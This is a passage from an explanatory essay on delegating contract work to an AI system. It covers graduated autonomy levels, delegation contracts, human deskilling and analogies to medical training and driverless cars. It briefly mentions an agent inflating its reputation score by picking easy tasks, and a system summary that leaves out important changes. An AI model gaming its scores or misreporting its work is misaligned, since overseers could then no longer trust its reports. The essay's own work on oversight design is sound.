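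Using a system more widely can also expose it to worse problems than those it was checked on. A system that answers suppliers at any hour will get replies that nobody would have sent to a manager at midnight, and suppliers who find that it grants concessions will ask for more. Its error rate on last year's correspondence would then be a poor guide to its future performance. Similarly, once extraction costs almost nothing, the company may run the system on 20-year-old contracts that nobody had bothered to read, which the lawyer's sample didn't include.

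Herrmann and colleagues also prove that delegating every possible decision requires extreme trust. If Alice and Bob have the same goals, it is rational for Alice to delegate every decision to Bob only if learning that he expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount would always lead her to expect that too. If their goals may differ, learning his beliefs and goals must also bring her preferences between actions into line with his.

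Delegating one kind of task is much less demanding, because greater accuracy or reach can make up for imperfectly matched goals. The proofs assume that both parties consistently maximise expected value, which neither companies nor language models do.

### What four proposals would allow after one pass

None of the main proposals for extending an AI system's authority gives a numerical threshold. They differ widely in what they would allow the company to do after 60 clean contracts.

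Tomašev and colleagues would split a task until someone can check the result of each part precisely, and delegate only the parts that can be checked this way. An agent would earn separate credentials for particular skills, partly because it could inflate a single overall score by choosing easy tasks. New agents would have spending caps and mandatory oversight, trusted ones would work with little intervention, and a sudden drop in reputation would automatically cancel an agent's permissions. Under these rules, the pass would count only towards English payment terms. The company couldn't delegate the whole task of advising on whether to sign, but it could delegate a part of it, such as comparing the price with last year's.

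Holmström proposes a "delegation contract" for each workflow, an internal record of what the system may do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop and who is accountable. The contract also sets one of three levels of autonomy. At the first, the system advises and a person acts. At the second, the system acts alone in narrow cases that pass predefined checks. At the third, it completes a whole class of routine actions without prior approval.

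Each move up a level is a new decision and needs evidence from that workflow. In Holmström's example of a billing department, the system may send a standard message about an invoice's status if the records match and no warning sign appears, but it may never waive a fee. After the system passes one check, the contract company could at most consider moving English payment terms to the second level. The other tasks would stay at the first.

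Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, define justified delegation as the largest class of tasks for which a system shows adequate competence, keeps within limited permissions, leaves evidence of its results and side effects, and returns to a safe state when something goes wrong. The 60 contracts are evidence only of competence. Emailing a supplier fails the last condition, however well the system writes, because nobody can undo the email once the supplier has read it. Zhu and Cai conclude that a more capable system may deserve less authority than a weaker one if its actions are harder to verify.

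Task-by-task deference, which the results of Herrmann and colleagues support, is the most permissive rule. Under it, the company may hand over a kind of task whenever it expects a better outcome from the system. If staff get 3% of payment terms wrong and the company expects the system to get 1.6% wrong, it could delegate payment terms at once. It could even delegate advice on signing if it expected better deals from the system than from its managers. The decision therefore depends entirely on the company's expectations, and people tend to overestimate how far an AI system's success will carry over to other tasks.

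The other three proposals guard against this by requiring separate evidence or permission, but none includes a test of whether organisations that follow it make fewer mistakes. The cost threshold can be used with any of them because it specifies how much evidence of competence is enough.

### Extending trust in small steps

If the company hands over one similar task at a time, each step puts little at risk and produces evidence for the next. Herrmann and colleagues compare this to a gambler who learns which slot machine pays best by trying several. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning method settled on the best choice about whether to delegate. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because it involves suffering some of the losses.

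Critics of gradual extension can reply that small steps add up. The system might start by extracting payment terms, then flag invoices that will soon fall due, draft requests for more time, send the routine ones, and accept whatever conditions the supplier attaches. Each task closely resembles the one before it, but the last commits the company's money, and the lawyer checked only the first. If each task is 0.9 similar to the previous one and the similarities multiply, the task ten steps later is only 0.35 similar to the first.

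Standards can slip in the same way. Suppose the company accepts each new task if its error rate is at most half a percentage point higher than the previous task's. The error rate could then rise from 0.5% on the first task to 3% on the sixth, which is too high for unreviewed payment terms. Mistaken approvals also accumulate over many tasks, as they do over many updates.

The company can avoid most of this by checking the system on each new task and comparing the results with that task's own cost threshold. The objection is then much weaker, because no approval depends on a chain of earlier ones. The system's authority could still grow without anyone deciding to extend it. Holmström gives the example of a drafting tool that gains a one-click send button, which makes accepting the system's text the easiest option. Later workers assume that earlier ones checked the output, and the threshold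 for calling in a person gradually rises. The company should therefore regularly list what the system's accounts can do and compare the list with what somebody approved.

### Keeping people able to check

Delegation also changes the people who delegate. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person whose skill θ grows with practice and decays without it, and who delegates a larger share of the work, p, whenever the AI does better:

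dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

Here θ_a is the AI's skill, Δ sets how strongly skill decays, and κ sets how quickly the person's habits change. All skills range from 0 to 1.

If the delegated share p stays fixed, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). When Δ is 2, a person who delegates a tenth of the work ends up with a skill of 0.82, and one who delegates half ends up with 0.33. If the share adapts, the only stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Small differences at the start can decide which of these a person reaches. For example, if Δ is 2 and the person and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5, the person eventually loses all skill if the initial share is above a third and reaches full skill if it is below.

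A better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. It can also raise performance for a long time before performance falls below what the person would have achieved alone. Huang and Vishnoi present this as a qualitative pattern, not a calibrated model of human behaviour. The complete loss of skill follows from their assumption that an unpractised skill decays to zero. If the AI is better than any person could become, the output won't suffer, but people may no longer be able to check it.

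A lawyer who reads 20 contracts a month instead of 800 could get worse at reading them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some work that the AI could do, to keep up their skills. The company can use its monthly sample for this by having staff extract the terms from the 20 contracts before they see the system's answers. This also stops them from simply agreeing with the system.

People who review everything can also become less attentive. Tomašev and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval lead people to approve by habit, and suggest requiring a written reason only when a case is critical or uncertain. Planting a few known errors each month would show whether reviewers still notice them.

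### Trainee doctors and driverless cars

Hospitals regularly decide which tasks a trainee may do without a senior doctor in the room. Many training programmes organise these decisions around "entrustable professional activities", a concept the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. They divide the job into units of work, such as admitting a patient, and give each trainee one of five levels for each unit:

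1. Watch only
2. Act with a supervisor present
3. Act with a supervisor quickly available
4. Act unsupervised
5. Supervise others

The same trainee can be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another. At level 2, a person would review every result from the contract system before anyone used it. At level 3, the system would go ahead but refer unclear cases to a person, and at level 4 the company would check only random samples.

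Supervisors also judge whether the trainee is honest, careful and aware of their own limits. A trainee who asks for help at the right moment needs less supervision than an equally skilled one who doesn't. That is a reason to check whether the contract system correctly reports finding no payment term when a contract has none.

The comparison has limits. Trainees have all been through medical school, so a supervisor already knows a lot about what they can do. Unlike a trainee, an AI system can be replaced overnight with a new version. A trainee's blind spot also affects only that trainee's patients, whereas the contract system's would affect every contract.

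Permission for automated vehicles depends on the conditions as well as the task. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, calls these conditions the operational design domain. They can include the type of road, speed, weather and time of day. When a level 3 vehicle is about to leave its domain, it signals a human driver to take over. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over.

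The contract company could limit unreviewed extraction to English contracts in digital text, worth less than $100,000, from suppliers whose templates the lawyer has already checked. An ordinary program can check these conditions before the AI system starts and send any contract that doesn't meet them to a person. The program can't screen out contracts with an unusual start date, because finding one requires reading the clause correctly.

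Rare cases can still cause trouble within the permitted conditions. In December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, because the software they shared wrongly predicted how the pickup would move while being towed at an odd angle. Sharing software also meant that one update could correct the mistake in every car.

Driverless cars also had to go on the road before anyone could prove how safe they were. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Developers started in limited areas and studied more frequent events, such as minor crashes. The company can similarly record every email draft that the manager has to correct. Serious mistakes may be too rare to count, but a draft that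 offers an unapproved discount is a warning even if nobody sends it.

### Decisions for the five tasks

German payment terms in digital text should be the next task the company stops reviewing, once the colleague in Munich has 149 clean checks on randomly chosen contracts. That number meets the 2% threshold without counting the English results. If a missed error costs closer to $470, the stricter target in the sampling plan applies. Scans need their own clean checks. If only 100 German contracts arrive each year, she should keep reviewing them all.

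The lawyer should keep reviewing every termination clause. The 60 checks planned for each type of result are far fewer than the 748 needed, and an error could stay hidden for years. The system can still save her time by quoting the clause it relied on, but when it reports that there is no clause, she has to search the contract herself.

She should also approve every redrafted clause. Software that marks each changed word will help her more than the system's own summary, which could leave out an important change.

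Managers should still decide whether to sign a contract. The system can collect facts for them, such as price changes since the last contract, as long as someone can check each fact against its source.

A manager should keep approving and sending every email draft. The first exception could be a fixed message confirming that an invoice has arrived, which the system may send only if the invoice number matches the company's records. This exception would need its own approval and checks. Even a year of good results would not be a reason to let the system send messages that mention money or dates.
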